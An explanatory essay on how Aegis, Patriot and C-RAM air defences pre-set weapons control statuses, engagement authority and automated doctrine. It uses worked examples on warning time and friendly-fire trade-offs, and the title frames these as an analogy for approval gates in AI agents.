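# Pre-set engagement modes and weapons control statuses in Aegis, Patriot and C-RAM, and what they suggest for AI agents

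## Why air defence crews grant authority to fire in advance

Air defence crews may have less than a minute between first seeing an attacking aircraft, missile or other flying weapon and its arrival. Armed forces therefore settle part of each firing decision beforehand. A commander decides what a unit may shoot at, who may order the shot, and how much the weapon may do by itself. The US forces have published a fair amount about how they do this with three systems, the ship-borne Aegis, the land-based Patriot and the short-range guns of C-RAM. Developers of AI agents, meaning AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using software tools, face a similar choice when they decide which of an agent's actions need a person's approval.

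### The three systems

Aegis links the radar, computers and missiles of US Navy cruisers and destroyers. The first ship to carry it, USS Ticonderoga, entered service in 1983. According to the U.S. Navy's public fact file *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), the radar can search, track and guide missiles at the same time and can follow more than 100 targets, and the system's core is a computer-based "command and decision element". *Theater Air Defense Cornerstones* (Foard, 2000) traces Aegis to a Navy study group that reported in 1965, and lists fast reaction first among the performance goals that grew out of the group's work.

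Patriot is a missile system that the US Army and several allied forces use against aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. Field Manual 3-01, *U.S. Army Air and Missile Defense Operations* (U.S. Army, 2020), explains how Army units use it. A Patriot unit generally sets up on or near an existing base. Its radar watches a sector rather than the full circle, so the unit must plan which way it faces, and the radar must support the missile in flight. Against aircraft, a Patriot crew typically fires when a commander elsewhere orders it to by voice or data link.

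C-RAM, short for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar, protects bases and other sites from projectiles already in the air. Its gun is a land version of Phalanx, the fast-firing, radar-guided weapon that Navy ships carry as a last defence against missiles. The Army manual has different rules for authorizing C-RAM and Patriot engagements. C-RAM engagements "cannot wait for authorizations" to travel through a chain of commanders, so the lowest level of command has the authority to fire.

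The Army has since issued a 2025 edition of the manual. *Development Trend of U.S. Army Air and Missile Defense Operations* (Zhang and Yu, 2026) compares the two editions and finds that the newer one puts much more weight on distributed and networked operations. Many of the 2020 definitions that matter here come from JP 3-01, a joint publication for all the US services, so a new Army edition would not by itself change them.

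### From detection to assessment

An engagement is the process of assigning a weapon to a target and firing at it. The services name the steps differently, but the sequence is much the same everywhere:

1. Detect. A sensor picks up an object that may be of military interest. The Army counts the constant watch over the airspace that comes before this as a step of its own.
2. Track. The system records the object's successive positions, which give its course and speed. Crews call an object that they follow in this way a track.
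3. Identify. The crew and the computers work out whether the track is friendly, neutral or hostile. They can send a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer correctly (identification friend or foe, or IFF), analyse the track's other characteristics, or check whether it is keeping to a route and altitude reserved for friendly aircraft.
4. Decide. The system estimates what the track is heading for and when it will get there, and pairs it with a launcher or gun. Whoever holds engagement authority, the right to decide that a unit will fire on a track, then permits the shot or refuses it.
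5. Fire. In the Army's definition this step runs from the launch or trigger pull to the impact.
6. Assess. The crew judges whether the shot worked and whether to fire again.

Computers do some of these steps far faster than people can. Watermolen (2025), in *The shield of the fleet*, a Navy article that is partly publicity, says that Aegis goes from detection to engagement in seconds. In her account, the computers merge data from several sensors into one track, operators choose the weapon, and the computers then calculate the timing and point of interception. The human part of identification and decision remains slow, especially when a crew has to describe a track to a distant headquarters and wait for an answer.

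### How many seconds there are

Against a missile that skims the sea, the curve of the Earth sets the limit. A radar cannot see below its horizon, and the distance at which a low missile comes into view is roughly

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where d is in kilometres, h₁ is the height of the antenna and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. The formula follows from geometry. A straight line from a point at height h touches a sphere of radius R at a distance of about √(2Rh), which for the Earth's radius of 6,371 km gives 3.57√h. Radio waves bend slightly downward in the atmosphere and so reach a little further. Engineers allow for this by pretending that the Earth is a third larger than it is, and the constant rises to 4.12.

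A radar antenna 15 m above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 m when it is about 25 km away. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 84 seconds, and one flying at 850 m/s covers it in 30. Doubling the antenna height to 30 m adds less than 7 km, because range grows only with the square root of height. That gives the crew 22 more seconds against the slower missile and 8 more against the faster one.

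These figures are the most warning that the ship's own radar can give in average air, though real conditions can lengthen or shorten the horizon. Waves, clutter and the attacking missile's small radar signature may delay detection until well after the missile has crossed the horizon, and the figures don't subtract the defending missile's flight time. However, an aircraft or another ship with a better view can give much earlier warning, and an attacker at high altitude comes into view at far greater range.

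An example with invented numbers shows how much the omissions matter. Suppose the radar needs 5 seconds to detect the missile and form a steady track, the interceptor averages 1,000 m/s and must hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship, and judging the result of a shot takes 3 seconds.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time from horizon to ship | 84 s | 30 s |
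| Latest moment to launch, counted from the horizon | 62 s | 19 s |
| Left for identifying and deciding, one shot | 57 s | 14 s |
| Left if the crew wants to see the result and fire again | 47 s | none |

The last row matters for how crews fire. The Army manual describes a method called shoot-look-shoot, in which the crew checks the first shot before taking a second, and a salvo, in which the crew fires two interceptors almost together because there is no time to look. Against the faster missile in the example, only a salvo or a single shot is possible, and the crew has 14 seconds to be sure of its target. If several missiles arrived together, the crew would have to divide those seconds among them.

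For C-RAM the horizon hardly matters, because the enemy fires from a few kilometres away. Without air resistance, a mortar bomb fired at 45 degrees to a range of 3 km would stay in the air for about 25 seconds, and the gun can reach it only during the last part of its fall.

### Two errors

An air defence crew can fail by holding fire on a real attacker, which then gets through, or by firing on a friend, as Patriot units did when they shot down allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Soldiers call the killing of one's own or allied forces fratricide, and shooting down a neutral airliner is the same error of identification. The Army manual cites both the "potentially catastrophic consequences of failed engagements" and the ever-present risk of fratricide as reasons for controlling fire closely.

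How quickly a crew fires affects both errors because evidence about a track builds up over time. A pilot whose transponder failed to answer the first query may answer the second, turn away or come up on the radio, and a controller may recognise a flight that has strayed off its route. A crew that fires early stops more attackers but gives friendly aircraft less time to be identified. The manual describes a similar trade-off between control modes. Under centralized control, a higher echelon must approve each engagement, which keeps the chance of hitting friendly aircraft low. Under decentralized control, the higher echelon only monitors and steps in by exception, which makes a unit more likely to engage a hostile aircraft as soon as it comes into range.

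The risk of granting authority to fire in advance depends on what share of the tracks are hostile. Suppose an identification check correctly flags 95% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 5% of friendly ones. If one track in a hundred is hostile, the check flags about six tracks per hundred, and five of those six are friends. During a raid in which half the tracks are hostile, the same check flags fifty per hundred, of which two or three are friends. A rule that is reckless on a quiet day may therefore be sound an hour later, which is a reason for commanders to limit permission to a stated area and time. The Army manual gives similar advice. It recommends tighter limits where many friendly aircraft are flying, and looser ones where the threat is high or where no friendly or neutral aircraft can be present.

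Better identification, however, reduces both errors at once, as does planning that keeps friendly aircraft out of areas where a gun may fire. For C-RAM and other short-range units, the Army relies on that planning and on early warning because crews can check so little once an incoming shell is in the air.

### Three separate settings

Before an attack a commander fixes three things, and it is easy to run them together.

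The rules of engagement are orders that state when and within what limits forces may fire. They govern in general which tracks a unit may fire on, and the weapons control status adjusts this for a given area and time. The status ranges from "hold", the most restrictive, through "tight" to "free". Commanders can set different statuses for different kinds of aircraft in the same airspace, for instance a looser one for small drones than for helicopters.

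Engagement authority, the authority to decide whether to fire, starts with the joint force commander, who can pass it down. It may rest with the area air defence commander, who runs air defence for the whole theatre, or with a regional commander, a battalion, a battery, a platoon or a single team. The level can differ by type of threat.

The third is which steps the machine takes alone, which depends on the weapon's engagement mode. In Patriot's automatic mode, the system starts engagements itself, but a commander can order an "engage hold" to stop it from engaging a particular track. Aegis crews can enter rules in the computer, including a type called Auto-Special, under which the ship fires on qualifying tracks unless someone stops it. The Army's "modes of control" (centralized, decentralized and autonomous) are easily confused with engagement modes, but they concern people. An "autonomous"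 unit is one that has lost all contact with its headquarters, regardless of what its weapons do by themselves.

A commander can change any of the three settings without changing the others. A unit might be allowed to fire on anything not known to be friendly and still need a soldier to initiate every launch. Another might run in automatic mode under rules that only a ballistic missile could satisfy. The settings still limit each other in practice, since automation saves little time if each track must wait for approval from a distant headquarters.

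### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on automated weapons describe the third setting by the human's role. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) defines a human as in the loop when the weapon can select targets and apply force only on a human command, and on the loop when a human can override what the machine does. A human is out of the loop when the machine selects targets and fires with no human input. In practice, if nobody acts, a weapon with a human on the loop fires and one with a human in the loop does not.

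Usage of these terms varies. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, gives "semi-autonomous" as another name for on-the-loop systems, whereas Patriot's semiautomatic mode keeps a human in the loop, because an operator must act before each launch. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that placing a human in, on or next to a loop conveys little about the actual control or oversight. For a weapon, the terms do at least specify whether it fires if the operator does nothing, but not whether the operator has the time and information to use the power to stop a shot.

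Operators may not have time to veto a shot in the situations where armed forces most want a human on the loop. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends in-the-loop arrangements where long periods separate decisions, and on-the-loop ones where human decisions may not be fast enough. But a veto is also a human decision. With 14 seconds to identify a target and decide, an operator who cannot approve each shot in time will often struggle to reject the wrong one. Much of the control then has to come from rules that people set before the missile appeared.

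### Authority and responsibility

Under US Army doctrine, commanders may delegate engagement authority to subordinates and should base that decision on the situation and their trust in those subordinates. When an air battle intensifies, for example, authority may go down to the leaders of teams that operate Avenger, a vehicle armed with short-range missiles. But commanders "cannot delegate responsibility", according to the manual, and they answer legally and ethically for their subordinates' actions as well as their own decisions.

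The passage concerns human subordinates. Applying it to a weapon in automatic mode takes a small further step. A machine cannot answer for anything, so the natural person to hold responsible is whoever chose the mode and the rules. That person can be hard to identify. Army officers command the Patriot units, but the area air defence commander, often from another service, controls their fire and writes the rules of engagement. The manual says this split presents challenges for Army commanders but does not lessen their responsibility for the mission. It is clearest about a unit that has lost every link to its headquarters and must fight on the last orders it received. The unit's commander is then responsible for its "actions or inactions" in controlling its fire, which include shooting down friendly aircraft and letting attackers through.

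## Weapons hold, weapons tight and weapons free

A weapons control status is a two-word order, "weapons hold", "weapons tight" or "weapons free", that sets which tracks a unit may fire on in a given area for a given time. A unit that has lost its headquarters must fight on its last orders, so they need to be short and hard to misread. The status applies to fighter pilots as well as missile and gun crews, and NATO forces use the same words.

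### The definitions

The U.S. Army took all three definitions from the joint publication JP 3-01:

- Weapons hold is the most restrictive status. Units may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders them to.
- Weapons tight is the normal status. Units may fire only on targets identified as hostile under the current rules of engagement.
- Weapons free is the least restrictive. Units may fire on "any target not positively identified as friendly" under the current rules.

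The wording above dates from December 2020, and newer editions of both documents may phrase it differently. The U.S. Army (2025) replaced its manual, and a new edition of JP 3-01 came out on 6 April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. The statuses remained in use. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding advisory that interprets doctrine, lists weapons control status as one of three tools for running an air battle. The other two are colour-coded attack warnings and fire control orders, which direct or stop fire on particular tracks.

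The area air defence commander declares the status or delegates that power to a subordinate. According to the Air Force advisory, delegation can extend down to the tactical level. The status governs what a unit may shoot at, and a separate warning colour affects how ready it must be. White means an attack is improbable, yellow that it is probable, and red that it is imminent or under way. A unit can therefore be under a red warning and still at weapons hold.

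A status can apply to one weapon system, one volume of airspace or one type of aircraft. If it applies to a type, the crew must identify the aircraft before it knows which status to follow. A small, slow radar return at low altitude could be an attack drone, for which the commander has declared weapons free, or a light aircraft, for which the status is tight. A status for a volume of airspace is easier to apply because the radar measures position directly. The Air Force advisory describes one example, the base defence zone, which extends no further than the range of the short-range weapons around an air base and has fixed procedures for entry, exit and IFF. Friendly pilots who know the zone can avoid it or follow the procedures, so an unknown track inside it is more suspicious than the same track elsewhere.

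### The statuses as sets

Let T be the set of all tracks that a status covers. Identification divides T into friendly tracks (F), neutral tracks (N), hostile tracks (H) and unknown ones (U). Let A be the tracks that are attacking the unit itself, and O the tracks that a higher authority has ordered it to engage. The three statuses then permit fire on these sets:

| Status | Tracks the unit may fire on |
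|---|---|
| Hold | A ∪ O |
| Tight | H ∪ A ∪ O |
| Free | H ∪ U ∪ N ∪ A ∪ O |

Each set contains the one above it, so loosening the status never rules out a shot that was already permitted. Apart from neutral tracks, tight and free differ only in U, the unidentified tracks, so a commander choosing between them is deciding whether units may fire on those tracks.

Under weapons tight, a unit may fire only at tracks identified as hostile, while under weapons free it may fire at any track not identified as friendly. In computing terms, tight is an allow-list and free is a deny-list. A friendly aircraft that can't be identified because its transponder has failed is therefore protected under weapons tight but a permitted target under weapons free.

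Read literally, the definition of weapons free allows fire on an airliner that the crew has identified as neutral, since neutral is not friendly. Any protection has to come from the definition's phrase about the current rules of engagement, which can forbid fire on neutral aircraft whatever the weapons control status. The word "positively" causes a second problem. In Army usage, positive identification comes from observing the target itself, for example by sight or by IFF, while procedural identification relies on whether an aircraft keeps to an agreed route, altitude or time. A friendly aircraft with a dead transponder that is flying exactly where it should be has only procedural identification, so a strict reading of weapons free would leave it unprotected. Commanders who want the route to count have to write that into the rules.

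### A hundred tracks

In a hypothetical case, a unit is following 100 tracks. It has correctly identified 80 as friendly and 5 as hostile. The other 15 are unknown, of which 3 are hostile and 12 are friendly aircraft whose IFF has failed. No track is attacking the unit, and no higher authority orders it to fire. The unit fires on every track it is allowed to fire on and never misses.

| Status | Tracks fired on | Hostile tracks that get through | Friendly tracks shot down |
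|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Tight | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Free | 20 | 0 | 12 |

Going from hold to tight stops five attackers without bringing down any friendly aircraft. Going from tight to free stops three more but brings down twelve friendly aircraft, or four for each extra attacker stopped. It also uses fifteen more interceptors, most of them on friendly aircraft.

The clean result for weapons tight depends on every identification being correct. If one of the five "hostile" tracks were really a friend, the unit would shoot it down under tight and under free, and an attacker misidentified as friendly would get through under all three statuses.

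Hold would also often do better in practice than its row shows. Headquarters could order the unit to fire on the five hostile tracks, and the result would then match weapons tight, except for any tracks that got through during the delay. Hold has the least downside when there are few tracks and enough time to ask headquarters about each.

How bad weapons free looks depends on what share of the unknown tracks is hostile. The next table varies only that share and keeps the number of unknown tracks at 15.

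| Hostile among the 15 unknowns | Extra attackers stopped by choosing free over tight | Extra friends shot down | Friends lost per attacker stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (7%) | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 (20%) | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 9 (60%) | 9 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 14 (93%) | 14 | 1 | 0.07 |

If a commander counted a friend shot down and an attacker let through as equally bad, free would be the better choice once more than half of the unknowns were hostile. The two are seldom equally bad. Let p be the probability that an unknown track is hostile, L the loss if an attacker gets through, and C the loss if the unit shoots down a friend. Firing on the track does less expected harm than leaving it alone when

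pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L).

The chance of hitting cancels out if it is the same for friends and attackers. Suppose an attacker that gets through would kill 30 people on average. If the unknown friends are two-seat fighters, the threshold is 2/32, or about 6%, so firing is justified in the example, where p is 20%. If they are airliners with 200 people aboard, the threshold is 200/230, or about 87%, and firing is far from justified. The formula counts only lives, so it leaves out, for example, the effect on an air campaign when pilots stop trusting the batteries below them.

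A single value of p for all fifteen unknowns hides differences among them. Suppose four of them are fast and low, and that these four include all three attackers. The commander could declare weapons free below a certain altitude and keep weapons tight above it. The unit would then fire on nine tracks, stop all eight attackers and shoot down one friend instead of twelve. This is the main benefit of limiting a status to a volume of airspace. It depends on the commander correctly guessing where the attackers will fly, and an attacker who learned of the boundary could stay above it.

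Repairing transponders or finding other ways to recognise friends also helps. If six of the twelve friends could be identified, six would be lost under weapons free instead of twelve. The share of hostile tracks among the remaining unknowns would rise from 20% to 33%, so failing to identify a track would also be stronger evidence that it is hostile.

### What counts as hostile

The status determines what a unit may do with a hostile track, but separate rules, which the Army calls hostile criteria, determine which tracks are hostile. An aircraft may meet the criteria if it begins an attack, appears to be in an attack posture, or does not give an appropriate friendly identification code. A drone may meet them by watching a friendly force. Crews generally treat ballistic missiles as hostile because their trajectory distinguishes them from friendly aircraft. Few ballistic missiles are therefore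 classed as unknown, so weapons tight and weapons free permit almost the same shots against them.

For aircraft, loose hostile criteria can cancel the effect of a strict control status. The Army's examples of such criteria include a missing identification code, and a commander could in principle declare an aircraft hostile for that alone. All 15 unknowns in the example would then count as hostile. Under weapons tight, the unit would fire on 20 tracks and shoot down 12 friendly aircraft, the same as under weapons free. If the criteria also required an attack posture, most of those 12 would no longer count as hostile. How cautious a unit's orders are therefore depends on the criteria as well as the status.

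It also matters who applies the criteria. The authority to label a track usually stays at the highest level that can manage the engagement, although short-range units normally receive it along with the authority to fire. Under weapons tight, a missile battery without that authority has to wait for someone else to declare a track hostile, so a delay makes a shot less likely. Delay has the opposite effect under weapons free, because the battery can fire before the track has been labelled.

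### Self-defence under weapons hold

"Weapons hold" sounds like an order not to shoot, but a unit under attack may still fire. The Army treats the right of self-defence as inherent in all rules of engagement and all weapons control procedures. Its wording is stronger than a permission. When aircraft or missiles attack their troops, commanders at every level "must take whatever action is necessary" in response. A commander who let an incoming missile hit the battery because the status was hold would have misunderstood the order. (An order to stop firing altogether exists too, under the confusingly similar name "hold fire".)

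How much weapons hold restrains a unit therefore depends on what counts as self-defence. According to the Air Force advisory, self-defence covers a threat of attack as well as a direct attack. Whether it extends to defending others varies, and commanders normally settle that in special instructions. This matters for air defence because most batteries exist to protect something other than themselves. Suppose a battery under weapons hold stands two kilometres from the runway it defends. The crew may fire at a cruise missile heading for the battery. If the missile is heading for the runway, permission to fire may depend on the special instructions, which the crew must already know because it has no time to look them up.

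The right to self-defence also means that a crew can mistakenly shoot down a friendly aircraft under weapons hold, the strictest of the three statuses. In the 100-track example, this didn't happen because nothing seemed to be attacking the unit. But if one of the twelve friends with failed IFF dived towards the battery on its way home, the crew might reasonably believe they were under attack and shoot it down. They would be relying on evidence too thin to identify the aircraft as hostile under weapons tight, but they would also fear for their survival. A commander who declares weapons hold to protect friendly aircraft should therefore also keep them from flying at the battery.

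### Who approves the shot

The Army lists the weapons control status under the rules of engagement, along with self-defence, identification criteria, fire control orders, levels of control and modes of control. The status is a procedural control, which means that people agree on it and publish it beforehand. Fire control orders are the main means of positive control, in which a commander who can see the tracks directs fire case by case.

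The Army's term for where engagement authority rests is the level of control. It is separate from the weapons control status, which limits the tracks a battery may engage. Under weapons tight, a battery may have the authority to fire but no hostile track to engage. Under weapons free, it may have five hostile tracks in view and still need the sector commander's approval to fire.

Under centralized control, the unit needs that approval for every engagement, so whatever its status, it waits for an order much as it would under weapons hold. In the 100-track example, suppose the unit is at weapons tight under centralized control and each request takes 20 seconds on a single voice circuit. The fifth answer arrives after 100 seconds, too late for a ship facing a sea-skimming missile that reaches it from the radar horizon in 84 seconds.

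Under decentralized control, a unit can fire without waiting for permission, but the higher echelon still has reasons to step in, partly because a weapons control status does not assign targets. Two batteries at weapons tight that both see the same five hostile tracks may each fire on all five, using ten interceptors when five might have been enough. The higher echelon can assign targets or tell one battery to cease fire on a track that the other is already engaging.

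The importance of a status therefore differs between weapons. Patriot crews usually need an order before they fire on an aircraft, so the status mostly sets an outer limit. Crews of the short-range Avenger more often identify an aircraft by sight and decide for themselves, so the status and the identification criteria are their main controls. A Patriot crew that loses communications also falls back on the last status it received.

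### An order to a unit and a setting on a machine

A weapons control status is an instruction to people, and an engagement mode is a setting on a weapon. Any status can be in force while the weapon is in either mode. The table shows what each combination permits if someone has set the weapon's rules to match the status.

| | Semiautomatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The operator launches only in self-defence or on order. | The machine launches only at tracks that its rules treat as attacks on the unit, or that a commander has ordered it to engage. |
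| Tight | The operator may launch at hostile tracks and may decline to. | The machine launches at every track that its data mark as hostile, unless someone stops it. |
| Free | The operator may launch at any track not known to be friendly and may decline to. | The machine launches at every track that its data do not mark as friendly, unless someone stops it. |

A weapons control status sets what a crew may fire on, but the crew can still choose not to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires on any permitted target unless someone stops it. The unit in the 100-track example fires on everything it may fire on, which describes a machine in automatic mode better than a careful crew. Suppose instead that an operator at weapons free looks at each of the 15 unknowns, recognises 8 of the 12 friends, and wrongly spares one of the three attackers. The unit then shoots down four friends and lets one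 attacker through, whereas the machine, under the same status, would have shot down all twelve friends and let no attackers through. The benefit of having an operator also depends on time. If all 15 tracks needed a decision within 14 seconds, the operator would have less than a second for each, and firing by hand would add little judgement.

Automatic mode is poorly suited to weapons hold. A machine can compute that a track is heading for its own position, but firing in self-defence requires judging whether the track is attacking. A commander who declares weapons hold because friendly aircraft are about to cross the area will usually want a person to make that judgement, which means also taking the weapon out of automatic mode.

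A weapon's settings can also lag behind the commander's order. When a commander changes the status from free to tight by radio, a crew in semiautomatic mode can comply at once by not launching at unknown tracks. In automatic mode, somebody must also change the machine's rules or mode, or enter the new status if the software accepts it as an input. Until then, the weapon will still launch at unknown tracks even though the crew is at weapons tight.

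## Aegis doctrine statements

A doctrine statement is a rule that an Aegis crew enters in the ship's computer. It specifies conditions on a track and the response the computer makes to any track that meets them all. Elsewhere in the armed forces, "doctrine" means published guidance on how to fight, such as the Army's air defence manual. Aegis sailors also use the word for these rules.

### The computer and its rules

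In Aegis, the Command and Decision computer, or C&D, applies doctrine to the tactical picture, meaning all the tracks the ship knows about. A separate computer keeps the picture. In the Navy's previous system, one computer kept the picture and also ran some fairly simple "what-if" software, according to naval historian Norman Friedman in Defense Media Network's *Aegis Air Defense System at Thirty*. The crew controls the doctrine on board, and some of it has nothing to do with firing. Friedman's example is a filter that stops slow-flying seabirds from swamping the computer that keeps the picture.

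Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper by a serving commander, describes the statements as if-then logic that operators enter at a console. She lists the properties of a track that a statement can test, drawing on a 1987 article by John Gersh in the *Naval Engineers Journal*:

- category (air, surface or underwater)
- position (range, bearing, altitude and map coordinates)
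- movement (course, speed, whether the track is approaching, and how near it will pass)
- identity
- the reply to an IFF query

All of these except identity come more or less directly from the ship's sensors. Identity is a label that a person or program has already assigned to the track, so a statement that tests it is only as reliable as that judgement.

### How the Navy came to automate decisions

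After the Second World War, sailors coordinated each ship's sensors and weapons by hand. Young (1992), in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants*, says that radar-directed anti-aircraft weapons made this impossible, because only computers could do the feedback calculations that kept radar and missile working together.

Those early computers did calculations for people who still made the decisions. Doctrine let crews store some of the decisions as well. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which advised the Navy on Aegis, describe the change in *Next Generation Combat Systems* (Schmid, Zitzman and colleagues, 2005). They write that people had once integrated a ship's systems through training and experience, while Aegis did so through automation and responses "governed by 'doctrine'". They cite this "automated doctrine" as a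 precedent for the broader automation they propose for later ships, in which a rule could raise an alert, recommend a course of action or change the system's own settings.

The idea spread to ships without Aegis. From 1987 to 1991, engineers from the United States and five allied countries studied how ships could defend themselves against missiles. According to *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001), the study proposed a short-range missile working under "automated rules of engagement defined by doctrine". The proposal led to the Ship Self-Defense System, which the Navy put on amphibious ships and aircraft carriers.

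### Four settings

In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how Aegis crews use doctrine. He visited the Aegis Training and Readiness Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch, who had earlier commanded the destroyer USS Ramage. Scharre says Aegis has four engagement settings, one manual and three that are types of doctrine the crew can activate. The four settings differ in who works out the firing solution (the calculations that let a missile meet its target) and in who fires.

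| Setting | What the computer does | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Follows the track and carries out the crew's commands | Choose the track, work up the firing solution and fire |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution for a qualifying track | Complete the engagement, decide to fire and fire |
| Auto SM | Carries out more of the engagement | Take a positive action before the missile can launch |
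| Auto-Special | Carries out the whole engagement and fires | Nothing, unless someone wants to stop the shot |

Only Auto-Special puts the human on the loop. Auto SM, despite its name, keeps a human in the loop. In the Ship Self-Defense System, the computer can order the engagement itself at the "auto" level and recommends one at the "semi-auto" level. A sailor moving from one type of ship to the other would have to relearn what "auto" means.

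An Aegis ship's automatic response depends on which doctrine statements are active and what kind of track is approaching, not on a single setting that the crew chooses for the whole ship. One statement might use Auto SM for aircraft while another uses Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning. Both can be active at once, and a track that meets neither set of conditions gets no automatic response.

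### From draft to activation

Work on a ship's statements begins months before the ship deploys. Galluch told Scharre that a doctrine review board, made up of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis, considers the expected missions, intelligence and region, then recommends statements for the captain to approve. According to Montgomery, some statements are general and others are specific to a threat. Montgomery adds that they also set which sectors the radar searches more intensively, and that the crew should update them when the ship moves to another region. A destroyer in the Persian Gulf might need different statements from one in the western Pacific because Iranian and Chinese missiles behave differently.

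*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat system manuals, requires them to describe the "doctrine management function", through which people enter doctrine by hand to adjust the system's automatic reactions. It also requires a volume that helps officers develop their ship's doctrine. This volume must explain what the combat system can and cannot do in manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation, but it may not recommend how to use those capabilities in a tactical situation, except as needed to demonstrate them.

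On arrival in the region, the crew tests the statements against real traffic. The radar is on and the doctrine is active, but a hardware switch prevents the weapons from firing. The crew looks for anything that would have caused a launch in peacetime. An airliner on a regular route or a radar reflection from the coast might unexpectedly meet a condition.

A test with no false matches is only limited evidence. Suppose that 1,000 harmless tracks pass and none triggers a launch. If each had a probability p of doing so, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.003. The result is therefore compatible with a false match about every 330 tracks, or about 15 in the next 5,000. Longer tests narrow the range, but they sample peacetime traffic. Scharre makes the same point about war, where the traffic will be different and an enemy will be trying to mislead the system.

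Crews group the tested statements into packages of two general kinds. Non-saturation doctrine is for when the crew has time to evaluate each threat. Saturation doctrine is for attacks with more threats than operators can handle, and Galluch described putting it behind "a one-push button". Before relying on such a package, he tested how its statements overlapped and what they did together.

Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine. The captain can delegate this authority in advance to the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's combat operations on watch, but only in writing as part of official orders. Activation takes seconds if the statements are ready. Galluch said that he was comfortable sailing for months with no statements active, and that ships activate them only when they expect a fight. The Navy is cautious largely because the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down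 an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Montgomery thinks this practice is becoming dangerous. Her paper opens with a fictional attack on a US destroyer on a peacetime mission in the South China Sea. Aegis is set to require an operator's permission to fire, and missiles flying at three times the speed of sound hit the ship less than five seconds after the general alarm. The example shows that Galluch's practice depends on the captain having some reason to expect a fight before the first missile appears. It can't show how likely a real attack is, and Montgomery acknowledges that an accidental launch in those waters could itself start a conflict.

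The case for leaving doctrine off is that the risk of firing on a harmless track grows with the time a statement is active. Suppose a statement wrongly matches a harmless track once in 1,000 hours. If it were always active under Auto-Special, the ship would fire on about four harmless tracks over a six-month deployment of 4,380 hours. If the captain activated it only for a ten-hour battle, the chance of firing on a harmless track would be about 1%. A captain who follows Montgomery's argument would need a statement that made false matches much less often, or a good reason to think that a surprise attack was likely.

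### The demonstration at Dahlgren

Galluch had his sailors show Scharre all four settings in the centre's simulator. He acted as captain, and the sailors sat at the consoles they would use at sea. For the manual shot, they put a simulated track on the screen, and three of them reported each step of the firing solution as they completed it. Galluch ordered the tactical action officer to unlock the weapons with a key and then gave the order to fire. Scharre timed the process at well under a minute.

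With Semi-Auto doctrine active, C&D worked out part of the firing solution, and the time to fire fell by more than half. The crew then fired under Auto SM, for which Scharre gives no time. Under Auto-Special, the missiles launched within "a handful of heartbeats" of the officer turning the key. No missile could have launched before he turned it. In a final run, the crew destroyed a missile in flight after C&D had fired it.

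These timings cover only the mechanics of a shot. The crew knew that a hostile target was coming, so the demonstration involved almost no identification. Even so, manual firing would be too slow for some attacks. In the earlier horizon example, the crew had 57 seconds against the slower missile, which is enough for about one manual shot, and 14 seconds against the faster one, which is not enough for any.

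Speed matters even more when several missiles arrive together. The next table shows a case in which all the missiles cross the horizon at once and the crew or the computer deals with them one at a time. The times per shot are invented but fit Scharre's description.

| Setting | Time per shot (invented) | Missiles at 300 m/s engaged in time | Missiles at 850 m/s engaged in time |
|---|---|---|---|
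| Manual | 40 s | 1 | 0 |
| Semi-Auto | 18 s | 3 | 0 |
| Auto-Special | 5 s | 11 | 2 |

Teams can overlap some of their work and Aegis can handle several engagements at once, so the real figures would be higher. But the table shows why Galluch considers manual control adequate against one or two missiles but not many. He said a watch is only ten or twelve people, who may also be controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats. "You want the man in the loop as much as possible," he told Scharre, but at some point the crew is overwhelmed.

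### A published statement

Real Aegis statements would show an enemy which tracks the ship will and won't fire on, so the Navy has good reason to keep them secret. Prengaman and colleagues do print an example for the Ship Self-Defense System, with one column for each type of defence. Its main entries are these:

| Entry | Short-range missile | Phalanx gun | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Air | Air | Air |
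| Identity threshold | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Source of the track | Radar | Radar | Any sensor |
| Minimum speed | 500 knots | 500 knots | None entered |
| Tactical response | Normal | Sensitive | Normal |
| Automation | Auto | Auto | Semi-auto |
| Missiles authorized | 2 | – | – |

The speed limit provides much of the protection for civilian aircraft. Five hundred knots (about 257 m/s) is slightly faster than an airliner usually cruises. But radar measures speed over the ground, and a strong tailwind can push an airliner past 500 knots. Other conditions, such as how close the track will pass to the ship, would then have to exclude the airliner.

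The "tactical response" entry controls how sure the system must be that a track is real. Radars sometimes form tracks out of waves, weather or jamming. The computer therefore gives each track a quality score,

Q = log₁₀(T),

where T is the average number of hours between false tracks as convincing as this one. A track of a kind that turns out to be false once in 24 hours starts with a score of 1.38. The score rises with each further detection and falls with each miss. The computer acts once the score passes a threshold that people have approved in advance.

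Prengaman and colleagues give the error rates that the Navy's ship-defence specialists generally accept: one false alert to the operators every 24 hours, one false recommendation to fire every x hours (x is classified), one false automatic gun engagement every 10x hours, and one false automatic missile launch every 100x hours. Each factor of ten adds one point to the required score, so an automatic missile launch needs a score two points higher than a recommendation. Officers who choose "Sensitive" instead of "Normal" accept a lower score and more false shots in return for a quicker reaction.

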